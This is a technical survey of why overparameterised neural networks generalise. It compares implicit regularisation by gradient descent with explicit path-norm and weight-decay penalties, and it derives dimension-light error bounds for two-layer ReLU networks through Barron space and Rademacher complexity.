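# Implicit regularisation by gradient descent and explicit path-norm penalties as explanations of why neural networks generalise

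## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Users care about how well it predicts on inputs outside that set. According to classical statistics, a model with more free parameters than data points is flexible enough to reproduce noise as easily as signal, so it should predict badly on new inputs. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet many of them predict well.

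Theorists have done a good deal of mathematical work on two explanations. The first is that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to find simple functions when it starts from small random weights, even though its objective has no term that favours simplicity. This is called implicit regularisation. The second is that networks that generalise well have a small path norm, a measure of the total size of their weights. Adding a penalty to the objective to keep the path norm small is called explicit regularisation. Both theories are most complete for networks with one hidden layer of neurons.

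### Two experiments that set the puzzle

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and varied only the number of hidden neurons. They shrank the images to 100 pixels, used 50,000 training images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10, and added no penalty. On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as more neurons were added, even when the weights outnumbered the training images. The textbook account predicts that it should rise, because neurons beyond that point add capacity without improving the fit.

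To test whether wider networks did better simply because they could better represent the true pattern, the three researchers trained a very small network (4 hidden neurons for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label with its prediction, so that a network of that size could represent the target exactly. With training sets of 2,000 images, test error still fell as width increased. It also fell after they randomised 5 per cent of the labels, which gave the wider networks some noise to memorise. They concluded that something other than size limits the effective complexity of a trained network, and conjectured that it was a norm of the weights that the optimiser keeps small. The experiment shows that width is not the controlling quantity, but it does not identify which quantity is.

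Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, also ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because the functions they can represent are, as a class, too limited to fit random labels. They replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, trained on 50,000 images, reached 99.34 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 10.61 per cent on test images, where guessing gives 10. With the true labels it reached 100 per cent in training and 50.51 per cent in testing, which is well below the 76 to 89 per cent that convolutional networks reached in the same study but five times the rate of guessing. The architecture, optimiser and number of weights were the same in both runs, so none of these can explain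 the difference without some reference to the data.

The same experiments weaken the case that explicit regularisation explains generalisation in ordinary practice. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, changed the one-layer network's test accuracy from 50.51 to 50.39 per cent, and such networks could still fit random labels with the penalty on. A penalty cannot explain why a network generalises if the network does just as well without it, although a stronger penalty might have had a different effect.

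### What a match between the explanations would mean

The two accounts have complementary gaps. In *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, E, Ma and Wu (2018) proved error rates that barely depend on the input dimension for networks trained with a path-norm penalty. They call the restriction to penalised networks the "most unsatisfactory aspect" of their result, since practitioners rely on implicit regularisation. The implicit account describes what practitioners do, but it needs a proof that the functions gradient descent tends to find generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this criticism from the philosophy of science in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theory has theorems connecting the simplicity of a class of models to generalisation. The newer accounts point to a property of an individual model, such as a low norm,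 and they argue that these accounts call the property "simplicity" without a comparable theorem linking it to generalisation.

One way to connect the two explanations is to prove that unpenalised gradient descent ends at the function a norm penalty would have chosen. A weaker result would also be enough, namely that gradient descent keeps the path norm within a constant factor of what the penalty achieves, even if the two functions differ, because the path-norm generalisation bounds depend on the trained network only through that norm. Gradient descent may instead generalise for a reason unrelated to the path norm, in which case both accounts could be correct, but about different networks. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, still lists "what implicit preference is imposed by the algorithm" among the field's organising questions.

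In a linear model, gradient descent can find exactly the solution that minimises the norm of the weights. Take the model w·x with two weights and a single training example, x = (1, 1) with label 2. Every w whose coordinates add up to 2 fits it perfectly. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the training input to w, so a run that starts at (0, 0) moves along the diagonal and stops at (1, 1). This is the shortest perfect fit, called the minimum-norm interpolator. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the argument carries over to any number of examples, because weights that start at zero stay in the span of the training inputs, and only one perfect fit lies there. A different starting point can lead to a longer solution. From (1, −1), where the model also predicts 0 on the example, the same algorithm ends at (2, 0).

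Even for linear methods of this type, a small norm does not reliably predict a low test error. When Zhang's team fitted MNIST exactly with one, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to about 390 and the error halved. The comparison shows that one cannot rank methods by norm alone, but it does not refute the norm account within either set of features, because the two norms come from different sets.

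### The network, its risk and its training

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σ_k a_k max(0, w_k·x), with k running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input with d coordinates, m is the width (the number of hidden neurons), w_k is the vector of hidden weights of neuron k, and a_k is its output weight. max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron outputs zero on one side of a plane in input space and grows linearly on the other, and the network adds up these outputs, weighted by a_k. Appending a constant coordinate to x lets the planes move away from the origin.

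The training risk of a network on n examples (x_i, y_i) is its average loss on them, for instance (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)². The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, so the sample alone does not determine it. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two risks. A network with zero training risk is called an interpolator.

Interpolators are easy to construct. Zhang and colleagues construct one with 2n + d weights by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, then placing the bend of one neuron just before each projected point. The first point activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time, whatever the labels. A network of width n can therefore fit any labels on n distinct inputs. Since the construction doesn't use any pattern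 in the labels, there is no reason to expect the network to predict well on other inputs. The question is why training finds interpolators that predict better than this one.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training risk fastest. With θ for the full list of weights, L for the training risk and η for the step size, the rule is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ). Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which gives stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights slide continuously downhill: dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Writing e_i = f(x_i) − y_i for the error on example i, the flow for one neuron is

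da_k/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i e_i max(0, w_k·x_i)

dw_k/dt = −(1/n) a_k Σ_i e_i x_i, summed over the examples with w_k·x_i > 0.

Much of the theory of implicit regularisation relies on the fact that gradient descent changes each layer's weights at a rate proportional to the size of the other layer's weights. If a neuron's output weight is tiny, its hidden weight vector hardly moves, even when the errors are large.

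### Rademacher complexity

To bound the generalisation gap, theorists measure how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Attach to each training input a random sign ε_i, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and look for the function in the class that correlates best with those signs. The Rademacher complexity of the class F is the average of that best correlation over all draws of the signs:

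R(F) = average over ε of the largest value, for f in F, of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i).

A class containing a single function has complexity zero, because on average a fixed function does not correlate with coin flips. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity at least 1. A standard theorem, which E and colleagues use in their 2018 paper, bounds the error of sample averages in terms of this complexity. If all functions in the class stay between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function's sample average lies within 2R + B√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of its true average, where R is the complexity averaged over samples. Applied to the losses of a class of networks, the theorem bounds the generalisation gap.

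The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this quantity directly. It suggests that the complexity of the unrestricted class is near its maximum, which would make the bound useless. A useful bound requires restricting the class to networks that are small by some measure other than their number of weights.

### Kernels and their function spaces

Suppose the hidden vectors w_k stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights are trained. This is the random feature model. It is linear in everything it learns, so the analysis of the linear example applies to it. As the width grows, the model depends on the inputs only through the function

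k(x, x′) = average over random w of max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x′),

which is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both inputs. Such a function is a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A kernel method predicts by adding up similarities to the training points, Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x), and learns only the coefficients α_i.

Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of the functions that its fixed features can build with finite norm. For the kernel above, these are the functions f(x) = average over w of α(w) max(0, w·x), and the RKHS norm of f is the smallest root-mean-square size of α(w) that produces it. A kernel method learns functions of small RKHS norm easily and other functions with difficulty. In the kernel regime, a very wide network trains almost exactly like a kernel method, even though its hidden weights are free to move.

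### The path norm and weight decay

The path norm adds up the contributions of the neurons, each one measured as the size of its output weight times the length of its hidden vector:

ℓ1 path norm = Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖₁

ℓ2 path norm = Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖₂

‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, and ‖w‖₂ is its Euclidean length. The path norm gets its name from the ℓ1 version, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input coordinate through a neuron to the output, then adds the absolute values of these products. The ℓ1 length of a vector is at least its ℓ2 length and at most √d times it. For example, a neuron with input weights w = (1, 2, 2) and output weight 4 contributes 4 × 5 = 20 to the ℓ1 path norm and 4 × 3 = 12 to the ℓ2 path norm. The counterpart for functions is the Barron norm, which is roughly the smallest path norm of any network, possibly infinitely wide,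 that expresses the function.

Terminology varies between papers. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, 2017) defines an "ℓ2-path regularizer" as the square root of the summed squares over all paths. For two neurons that contribute 12 and 5, this regularizer is 13, while the ℓ2 path norm as defined above is 17.

A symmetry of ReLU neurons makes these products natural to measure. Dividing a neuron's output weight a by a positive number c and multiplying its hidden vector w by c leaves the network's function unchanged, because max(0, c w·x) = c max(0, w·x). The path norm also stays the same, because |a/c| ‖cw‖ = |a| ‖w‖.

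Weight decay lacks this invariance. It penalises half the sum of all squared weights, ½ Σ_k (a_k² + ‖w_k‖₂²), and rescaling changes that sum. For a neuron with |a| = 4 and ‖w‖₂ = 3, the penalty is ½(16 + 9) = 12.5. Rescaling with c² = 4/3 makes both factors equal to √12, about 3.46. The function is unchanged, but the penalty falls to ½(12 + 12) = 12, which is the neuron's ℓ2 path norm. This is the smallest penalty any rescaling can give, because half the sum of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers, with equality only when the numbers are equal.

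The same reasoning applies to each neuron, and Neyshabur and colleagues used it in 2014 to show that training with weight decay is equivalent to training with an ℓ2 path-norm penalty. For any weights, the weight-decay penalty is at least the path norm. Rescaling each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length makes the two penalties equal without changing the training risk, so the minimum of risk plus penalty is the same for both. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) states that, in networks of any architecture, every ReLU neuron is balanced in this way wherever weight decay reaches its minimum. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that if the unpenalised loss has minimisers, the penalised minimisers approach those with the smallest norm as the penalty strength shrinks to zero.

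So the familiar weight decay penalty is equivalent to a path-norm penalty. This equality has two limits that matter for the comparison with gradient descent. It concerns the ℓ2 path norm, whereas E, Ma and Wu penalise the ℓ1 version. It also concerns the minimum of a penalised objective, so it does not describe where training goes when there is no penalty.

The equality also shows how a path-norm penalty differs from a kernel method. If every neuron is rescaled so that its hidden vector has length 1, the ℓ2 path norm is Σ_k |a_k|, while the RKHS norm depends on the squared output weights. Replacing one neuron of output weight 12 with 100 copies of weight 0.12 each keeps the sum of absolute values at 12 but reduces the sum of squares from 144 to 1.44. A penalty on squares therefore favours spreading the output over many features, while a penalty on absolute values allows the network to rely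 on a few. Consistent with this, the 2014 paper shows that once the width exceeds n, the weight-decay problem is equivalent to one over an infinitely wide network, and that this infinite problem always has a solution with at most n + 1 active neurons. Extra width then does no harm, which fits the result of the width experiment.

Gradient descent, unlike the path norm, is sensitive to how a function is split between the layers. For a single neuron and an input of length 1 pointing along w, the output changes under gradient flow at a rate of a² + ‖w‖² per unit of error. That rate is 25 for the neuron with weights 4 and 3, 24 for its balanced version, and 145 for the version with weights 12 and 1, although all three compute the same function and have path norm 12. The effect can be severe in a deeper network. In the 2017 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent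 on MNIST did much worse from an unbalanced starting point than from a balanced one that computed the same function. *Path-SGD* (2015) introduced a training rule without this sensitivity.

### Three meanings of "small initialisation"

The outcome of training depends on the starting weights, so claims about implicit regularisation usually specify a "small" initialisation, which can mean at least three things. *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) gives the hidden vectors length 1 and makes only the output weights small. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compares several scalings, including that of kernel theory, in which the individual weights are of ordinary size and a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum limits the output, where m is the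 number of neurons. Work on feature learning often makes the weights in both layers small. For example, *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) initialises every weight in a network of 100 neurons with a standard deviation of 1/m², or 0.0001.

| Convention | Hidden weights at the start | Output weights at the start | Factor in front of the sum | ℓ2 path norm at the start |
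|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small output layer | random direction, length 1 | +β or −β, with β for example 1/m or 1/√m | 1 | mβ |
| Kernel scaling | normal, standard deviation 1 | normal, standard deviation 1 | 1/√m | about 0.8 √(md) |
| Both layers towards zero | normal, standard deviation s | normal, standard deviation s | 1 | about 0.8 m s² √d |

The last column follows from the definitions if the factor in front is counted as part of the output weights. With m = 10,000 neurons and d = 100 inputs, the initial path norm is 1 for a small output layer with β = 1/m, 100 for β = 1/√m, about 800 under kernel scaling, and less than 10⁻¹¹ when the weights in both layers have standard deviation 1/m².

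An initialisation called "large" can also have small weights. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) draws all weights with standard deviation m^(−γ), where m is the number of neurons, and calls the initialisation "large" whenever γ is below 1/2. With γ = 1/4 and 10,000 neurons, a typical weight is about 0.1, and it shrinks further as the network widens.

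## Why penalising the path norm gives error rates that barely depend on input dimension

An a posteriori error bound depends on the network that training produced, for instance through its path norm, so it can be computed only after training. An a priori bound depends instead on the target, the function that generated the labels, so it predicts how much data a given accuracy requires. E and colleagues, who took these terms from numerical analysis, proved an a priori bound for two-layer ReLU networks trained with an ℓ1 path-norm penalty. If a network of moderate path norm can represent the target, their bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and the input dimension d enters only through √(ln d).

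For comparison, a method whose error falls as n^(−1/d) needs 2^d times as much data to halve its error. That is about 1,000 times as much for 10 input dimensions and an impractical amount for 100, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. At a rate of 1/√n, halving the error takes four times as much data in any dimension.

The theorem assumes that every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and that the target f* takes values between 0 and 1. The network clips its output to the same range, and the loss is half the squared error.

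### Barron space

The target must belong to Barron space, which takes its name from the statistician Andrew Barron, who pioneered this line of work in the early 1990s. It consists of the functions that one can write as an infinitely wide network,

f(x) = average over w of a(w) max(0, w·x).

The hidden vectors w are drawn from a probability distribution π and all have ℓ1 norm 1, and a(w) is the output weight for w. Many pairs of a and π can produce the same function f. The Barron norm γ(f) is the smallest root-mean-square size of a(w) among these pairs.

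A network with two neurons that contribute 12 and 5 to its ℓ1 path norm shows how the Barron norm relates to the path norm. If π gives each neuron probability 1/2, the output weights must have sizes 24 and 10 for the average to reproduce the network, and their root mean square is 18.4. If the probabilities are instead proportional to the contributions, 12/17 and 5/17, both output weights have size 17, and so their root mean square is also 17. This is the minimum for these neurons, because the root mean square is never below the mean absolute value, which is 12 + 5 = 17 for every π. The Barron norm of a network is therefore at most its ℓ1 path norm. It can be lower, since other neurons may express the same function with a smaller path norm.

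The same reweighting works for infinitely wide networks. It makes the size of a(w) constant, so minimising its mean, its root mean square or its maximum gives the same number. E and colleagues defined a separate norm for each of these measures, but Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) point out in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* that the norms are all equal for ReLU networks.

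For a fixed π, the functions that can be represented form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the random feature model that draws its hidden vectors from π. A function's RKHS norm is the smallest root-mean-square size of any a(w) that represents it. Barron space is the union of these spaces over all π, and a function's Barron norm is its smallest RKHS norm across them.

A kernel method fixes π before training, and a poor choice can make the RKHS norm much larger or exclude the function from the RKHS. If π gives the larger neuron in the example a probability of only 1 per cent, its output weight must be 1,200 and the norm rises to about 120. If π leaves that neuron out, the function is not in the RKHS. A network can change its hidden vectors during training, which amounts to choosing π from the data, so E and colleagues describe a two-layer network as an adaptive kernel method.

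### A small network near the target

The proof first shows that a finite network with a small path norm comes close to the target. Draw m hidden vectors w_1, …, w_m independently from the best π and average their neurons:

f_m(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a(w_j) max(0, w_j·x).

Each term has mean f*(x) and mean square at most γ², where γ is the Barron norm of the target. The bound on the mean square holds because w·x is at most the ℓ1 norm of w times the largest coordinate of x, and both are at most 1. Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m, so the expected squared error of f_m is at most γ²/m. The input dimension does not appear in this bound because the variance of an average depends on the number of draws, not on the dimension of the space they come from.

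The path norm of f_m is the average of |a(w_j)| over the draws, and its expected value is at most γ. What remains is to find a single draw that is good in both respects. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches three times its mean with probability at most 1/3 and twice its mean with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities add up to 5/6, so at least one draw in six has both

squared error ≤ 3γ²/m and path norm ≤ 2γ.

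So such a network exists. For a target with γ = 2, 1,200 neurons are enough to bring the squared error down to 0.01, whether the input has ten coordinates or ten thousand, and the path norm stays below 4 for any number of neurons. Earlier authors had proved similar approximation results, but E and colleagues needed an explicit bound on the path norm. The factors 3 and 2 are by-products of the argument and disappear if the representation is reweighted so that |a(w)| is constant. Every draw then has path norm exactly γ, and some draw has squared error at most γ²/m.

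### Why the complexity depends on neither width nor, to speak of, dimension

The second ingredient is a bound on the Rademacher complexity of all networks with ℓ1 path norm at most Q, that is, on how well they can correlate with random signs ε_i attached to the training inputs. For a given network, write u_k for the hidden vector of neuron k divided by its ℓ1 length, and let

S(u) = Σ_i ε_i max(0, u·x_i)

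be the correlation of a single neuron with the signs. By the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, the length of each hidden vector can move out of the ReLU, and the network's correlation becomes

Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) = Σ_k a_k ‖w_k‖₁ S(u_k) ≤ (Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖₁) · max_u |S(u)| ≤ Q · max_u |S(u)|.

A network with path norm at most Q therefore fits noise as well as it can by putting all of that norm on the one neuron that fits the noise best. Its ability to fit noise then depends on Q and the complexity of a single neuron, not on the width m.

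We can simplify that neuron further with two standard steps. Removing the absolute value around S(u) loosens the bound by at most a factor of 2, because the signs are symmetric. Removing the ReLU does not loosen it further, because the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers and so cannot increase the complexity of a class. We then only have to maximise the linear function u·(Σ_i ε_i x_i) over vectors u of ℓ1 length at most 1.

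The choice of the ℓ1 norm matters at this point. The set of such vectors is a polytope with only 2d corners, one in the positive and one in the negative direction of each coordinate, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. So the maximum is simply the largest coordinate, in absolute value, of Σ_i ε_i x_i. Each coordinate is a sum of n terms of random sign and size at most 1, which typically comes to about √n. The largest of 2d such sums is on average at most √(2n ln(2d)), because large values are exponentially rare. Dividing by n and restoring the factors gives

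R ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

With n = 10,000 this is 0.049Q for 10 inputs and 0.078Q for 1,000 inputs.

Liu and colleagues express the same calculation as a sample size, using Gaussian noise in place of random signs. The complexity of networks with ℓ1 path norm at most R is below ε once n exceeds 8R² ln(d)/ε². For R = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 7,400 examples with 10 inputs and 22,000 with 1,000 inputs. For the ℓ2 path norm they obtain 4R²/ε², which doesn't depend on d and gives 1,600 examples.

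The ℓ2 figure is too low for the inputs considered here because it assumes they have Euclidean length at most 1. A point with 1,000 coordinates between −1 and 1 can have length √1000, which raises the requirement a thousandfold, to 1.6 million. However, the same network can have a much larger ℓ1 than ℓ2 path norm. If each hidden vector uses a single coordinate, the two norms are equal and the ℓ1 bound is far stronger. If each hidden vector spreads its weight evenly over all d coordinates, the ℓ1 norm is √d times larger, which removes the ℓ1 bound's advantage. The logarithm is therefore most useful for networks whose neurons each depend on a few inputs.

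### From the two bounds to an error rate

The Rademacher bound applies to a value of Q that one fixes in advance, but training determines the path norm. E and colleagues therefore apply it to Q = 1, 2, 3 and so on at once, allotting to each value a share of the failure probability δ proportional to 1/Q². With probability at least 1 − δ, every network θ then satisfies

population risk ≤ training risk + λ_n (‖θ‖_P + 1) + a confidence term, where λ_n = 4 √(2 ln(2d)/n).

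Here ‖θ‖_P is the ℓ1 path norm, and the confidence term is of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. The bound is a posteriori because it depends on the trained network's norm.

It also shows how strong the penalty should be. Training minimises the training risk plus λ(‖θ‖_P + 1), where the 1 only simplifies the proof. If λ is at least λ_n, this sum is an upper bound on the population risk, up to the confidence term.

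The trained network is by definition a minimiser of the penalised risk, so its penalised risk cannot exceed that of the network sampled from the target. The sampled network never has to be found, since its existence is enough. With λ = λ_n, the argument then runs as follows:

population risk of the trained network
≤ penalised risk of the trained network + confidence term
≤ penalised risk of the sampled network + confidence term
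≤ population risk of the sampled network + 2λ_n(2γ + 1) + confidence terms.

The last line applies the bound on the generalisation gap once more, this time to the sampled network, whose path norm is at most 2γ. Its population risk is at most a constant times γ²/m. For general λ ≥ λ_n, the theorem states that, up to a universal constant,

squared error ≤ γ²/m + λγ̂ + (γ̂ + √(ln(n/δ)))/√n,

where γ̂ is the larger of γ and 1. The width appears only in γ²/m, which falls as the network grows. About √n neurons, or 100 for 10,000 examples, are enough to bring that term down to the order of the others, and any number beyond that does no harm.

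Earlier bounds are useful only for some network widths m. E and colleagues compare theirs with Barron's 1994 bound for regularised sigmoid networks, in which the error is of order 1/m + md ln(n)/n. The second term grows with m, and the bound becomes useless when m approaches n. A later bound by Klusowski and Barron depends only logarithmically on the dimension d, but it falls slowly, as (ln(d)/n)^(1/3), and requires m to be close to √n.

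At n = 10,000, λ_n is about 0.098 for 10 inputs, 0.156 for 1,000 inputs and 0.215 for a million. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 therefore raises λ_n by a factor of 1.6, and using 2.5 times as much data would offset that increase.

The theorem is much more informative about how the error scales than about its size. For a target with γ = 1, the term 2λ_n(2γ + 1) in the bound equals 6λ_n, which at n = 10,000 is 0.59 for 10 inputs and 0.94 for 1,000. The loss can never exceed 0.5 in this setting, so the bound guarantees nothing at that sample size. Predicting 1/2 everywhere, without any training, gives a loss of at most 0.125, and 6λ_n falls below that only at about 220,000 examples for 10 inputs and 560,000 for 1,000. In their experiments, E and colleagues set λ to a tenth of λ_n, noting that the condition λ ≥ λ_n is not necessarily optimal.

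Noise in the labels changes little. Suppose each label is f*(x) plus an independent error whose tails fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian. The squared loss then has no upper limit, so E and colleagues cap it at B²/2, where B grows like ln n, and multiply the penalty by B. The bound becomes, up to a constant,

γ²/m + λBγ̂ + (B²/√n) (γ̂ + √(ln(n/δ)) + c + √(v/(λ√n))),

where v is the variance of the noise and c is a constant that describes its tails. With λ close to λ_n, the last square root stays bounded as n grows, so the noise costs only logarithmic factors. For classification into two classes, the same method gives a weaker rate, n^(−1/4), for the excess probability of a wrong label. E and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would improve it.

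The proof uses the penalty only to compare the trained network with the sampled one. The guarantee would therefore hold for any other training method that achieved an equally low sum of training risk and λ_n times the path norm. E and colleagues also show that the penalised minimiser's path norm stays bounded as n and m grow, provided m is at least of order √n. A network trained by gradient descent without a penalty does not automatically satisfy a comparable bound. The theorem also requires λ ≥ λ_n, so it does not cover the limit of a vanishing penalty, in which the network fits every label exactly.

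### A faster rate, and a limit for linear methods

The rate 1/√n is close to, but not exactly, the best possible in high dimension. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, determined the optimal exponent for a closely related problem. Their inputs lie in the unit ball, their labels carry Gaussian noise, and their network has an additional, unpenalised linear term. They measure the size of a function by the smallest ℓ2 path norm of any network that expresses it, including infinitely wide networks. They originally defined this quantity as a total variation of second derivatives, computed after a Radon transform, which integrates the function over planes. They proved that the resulting function space is the variation space of ReLU networks, the ℓ2 counterpart of Barron space.

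Among all functions whose norm is at most a constant C, they consider the one that fits the training data best. Its mean squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

They also proved that the rate is minimax, meaning that no method can do better, up to those factors, on the hardest function in the class. The exponent is 4/5 for one input and approaches 1/2 as d grows. Because the norm is the ℓ2 version, the result applies directly to weight decay. A network of width at least n attains the rate if it reaches the global minimum of the training loss plus a suitable weight-decay penalty.

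The exponent follows from the size of the function class, measured by its metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) recounts that the entropy of the class of functions with variation norm at most 1 grows as ε^(−2d/(d+3)). Yang and Barron's classical result is that, for classes of this kind, the best achievable error is the ε at which the entropy equals nε². Setting ε^(−2d/(d+3)) = nε² and solving for the squared error gives ε² = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

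Parhi and Nowak proved that, on the same class of functions, every linear method has error at least of order n^(−3/(d+3)) for the hardest target. Here, a method is linear if, for given training inputs, its prediction is a linear function of the training labels. Kernel ridge regression, the standard kernel method with a squared-norm penalty, is an example. The table shows how much more data is needed to reduce squared error tenfold at each of the two rates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

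| Inputs d | Exponent, penalised network | Data needed for a tenfold reduction | Exponent, best linear method | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 18 times | 0.75 | 22 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 59 times | 0.23 | about 22,000 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 94 times | 0.03 | about 2 × 10³⁴ times |

With one input, each ReLU neuron bends the function at a single point, and its contribution to the path norm is the size of the change in slope there. The path norm therefore adds up the absolute changes in slope, so a few sharp bends add no more to it than many gentle ones with the same total change. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, penalises the integral of the squared second derivative, which is infinite for any function with a sharp bend. Parhi and Nowak fitted a spline and a path-norm-penalised network to noisy samples of a function that oscillates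 quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere. The spline flattened the fast oscillations when its penalty was strong and followed the noise in the slowly oscillating region when its penalty was weak. The network fitted both regions well with a single penalty strength.

With two inputs, they compared the network with a thin-plate spline, the corresponding kernel method for surfaces. The network did well on a triangular wave that varies in only one direction, but the spline did badly. Both did well on a sum of three smooth Gaussian bumps. The lower bound concerns the hardest targets in the class, so a kernel method can still do well on a smooth one. They tuned the penalties by hand and judged the results by eye, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't measure the gap in error between the two methods.

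### What the faster rate costs in constants

In high dimension the improvement over 1/√n is slight. The two exponents differ by 3/(4d + 6), which is about 0.007 for input dimension d = 100. With a million examples, the faster rate makes the bound smaller by a factor of only 1.1. This gain matters only if the constant in front does not grow with the dimension, but the constants in Parhi and Nowak's theorems depend on d in an unspecified way.

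The uncertainty comes from the sharp entropy and approximation rates that Siegel and Xu established, on which these results rely. According to *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025), their approximation rate lacks tractable constants, meaning constants known to stay manageable as the dimension grows. Liu and colleagues point out that if the constant grows like c^d for some c above 1, it brings back the curse of dimensionality, even though the exponent appears to avoid it.

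They therefore derived a slightly slower rate with an explicit constant. They treat the networks of ℓ1 path norm at most 1 as combinations of single neurons and use the fact that single neurons form a simple class. This gives a metric entropy of at most 6144 d⁵ ε^(−2d/(d+2)) when d is above 5. For a network that minimises the penalised risk and has path norm at most R, the squared error then contains three main parts: the penalty level λ, an approximation term R²/m, and an estimation term of order

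R² d² n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)).

A further term accounts for very large labels, since the theorem allows noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian's.

Because the factor is d², this bound does not grow exponentially with input dimension, but d² is still large. The rate improves on 1/√n by a factor of n^(1/(2d+2)), so the sample size would have to exceed d^(4d+4) to make up for d². With 10 inputs that is 10⁴⁴ examples. No data set could be that large, so in practice the older bound of E and colleagues, which has a slower rate but a factor of only √(ln d), is smaller, leaving aside the remaining constants and the difference between R² and γ. The newer bound is therefore better evidence about the asymptotic exponent than about the error of an actual network.

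Liu and colleagues also looked for an algorithm that finds the minimiser, since their theorem, like the others, assumes that training reaches it. For fixed training inputs, a ReLU neuron can be active on only finitely many subsets of the examples. Treating each subset separately makes the penalised problem convex, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. The number of subsets can be as large as 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data matrix, which is at most d. With 100 examples and rank 10 this is about 4 × 10¹⁵, so the method is practical only for data of very low rank.

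They tested the path-norm penalty on a synthetic problem with 3 inputs, where the target was a single ReLU neuron, and on a breast-cancer data set with 569 patients and 30 features. On the synthetic problem, the path-norm solution and a kernel method improved at the same rate, which they attribute to the low dimension. On the medical data, the path-norm solution had a much lower test error than the kernel method, but the solver was slow and unstable. They do not present the method as a replacement for stochastic gradient descent.

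Until recently, the optimal exponent was known for the ℓ2 path norm but not for the ℓ1 version that E and colleagues penalise. Li, Liu and Shi (2026) show in *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that an ℓ1 penalty also reaches n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to a factor of ln n, when the noise has Gaussian-like tails. They prove a matching lower bound over Barron space, so the exponent is now settled for both norms. Their proof draws on the same approximation theory as Parhi and Nowak's. The best dependence of the constant on d remains open.

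### Other activations

All these arguments require moving a positive factor from a neuron's hidden weights to its output weight. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) do not allow this, and for some of them the path norm fails as a measure of size. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so a neuron whose hidden weights are all zero and whose output weight is 1,000 adds 500 to the output everywhere but contributes nothing to the path norm.

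Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, get round this by building the activation itself out of ReLUs. A smooth function of one variable is a straight line plus a continuous sum of ReLUs, in which the ReLU that bends at the point t has a weight equal to the function's second derivative at t. Replacing each neuron by its ReLU version turns the whole network into a wider ReLU network, and since the complexity bound ignores width, the extra neurons are free. What counts is the path norm of the replacement. Li, Ma and Wu bound it by the activation's own cost times

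Σ_k |a_k| (‖w_k‖₁ + |b_k| + 1),

where b_k is the bias of neuron k, a constant that it adds to w_k·x. The added 1 charges for the output weight even when the hidden weights are zero, which removes the problem with the sigmoid.

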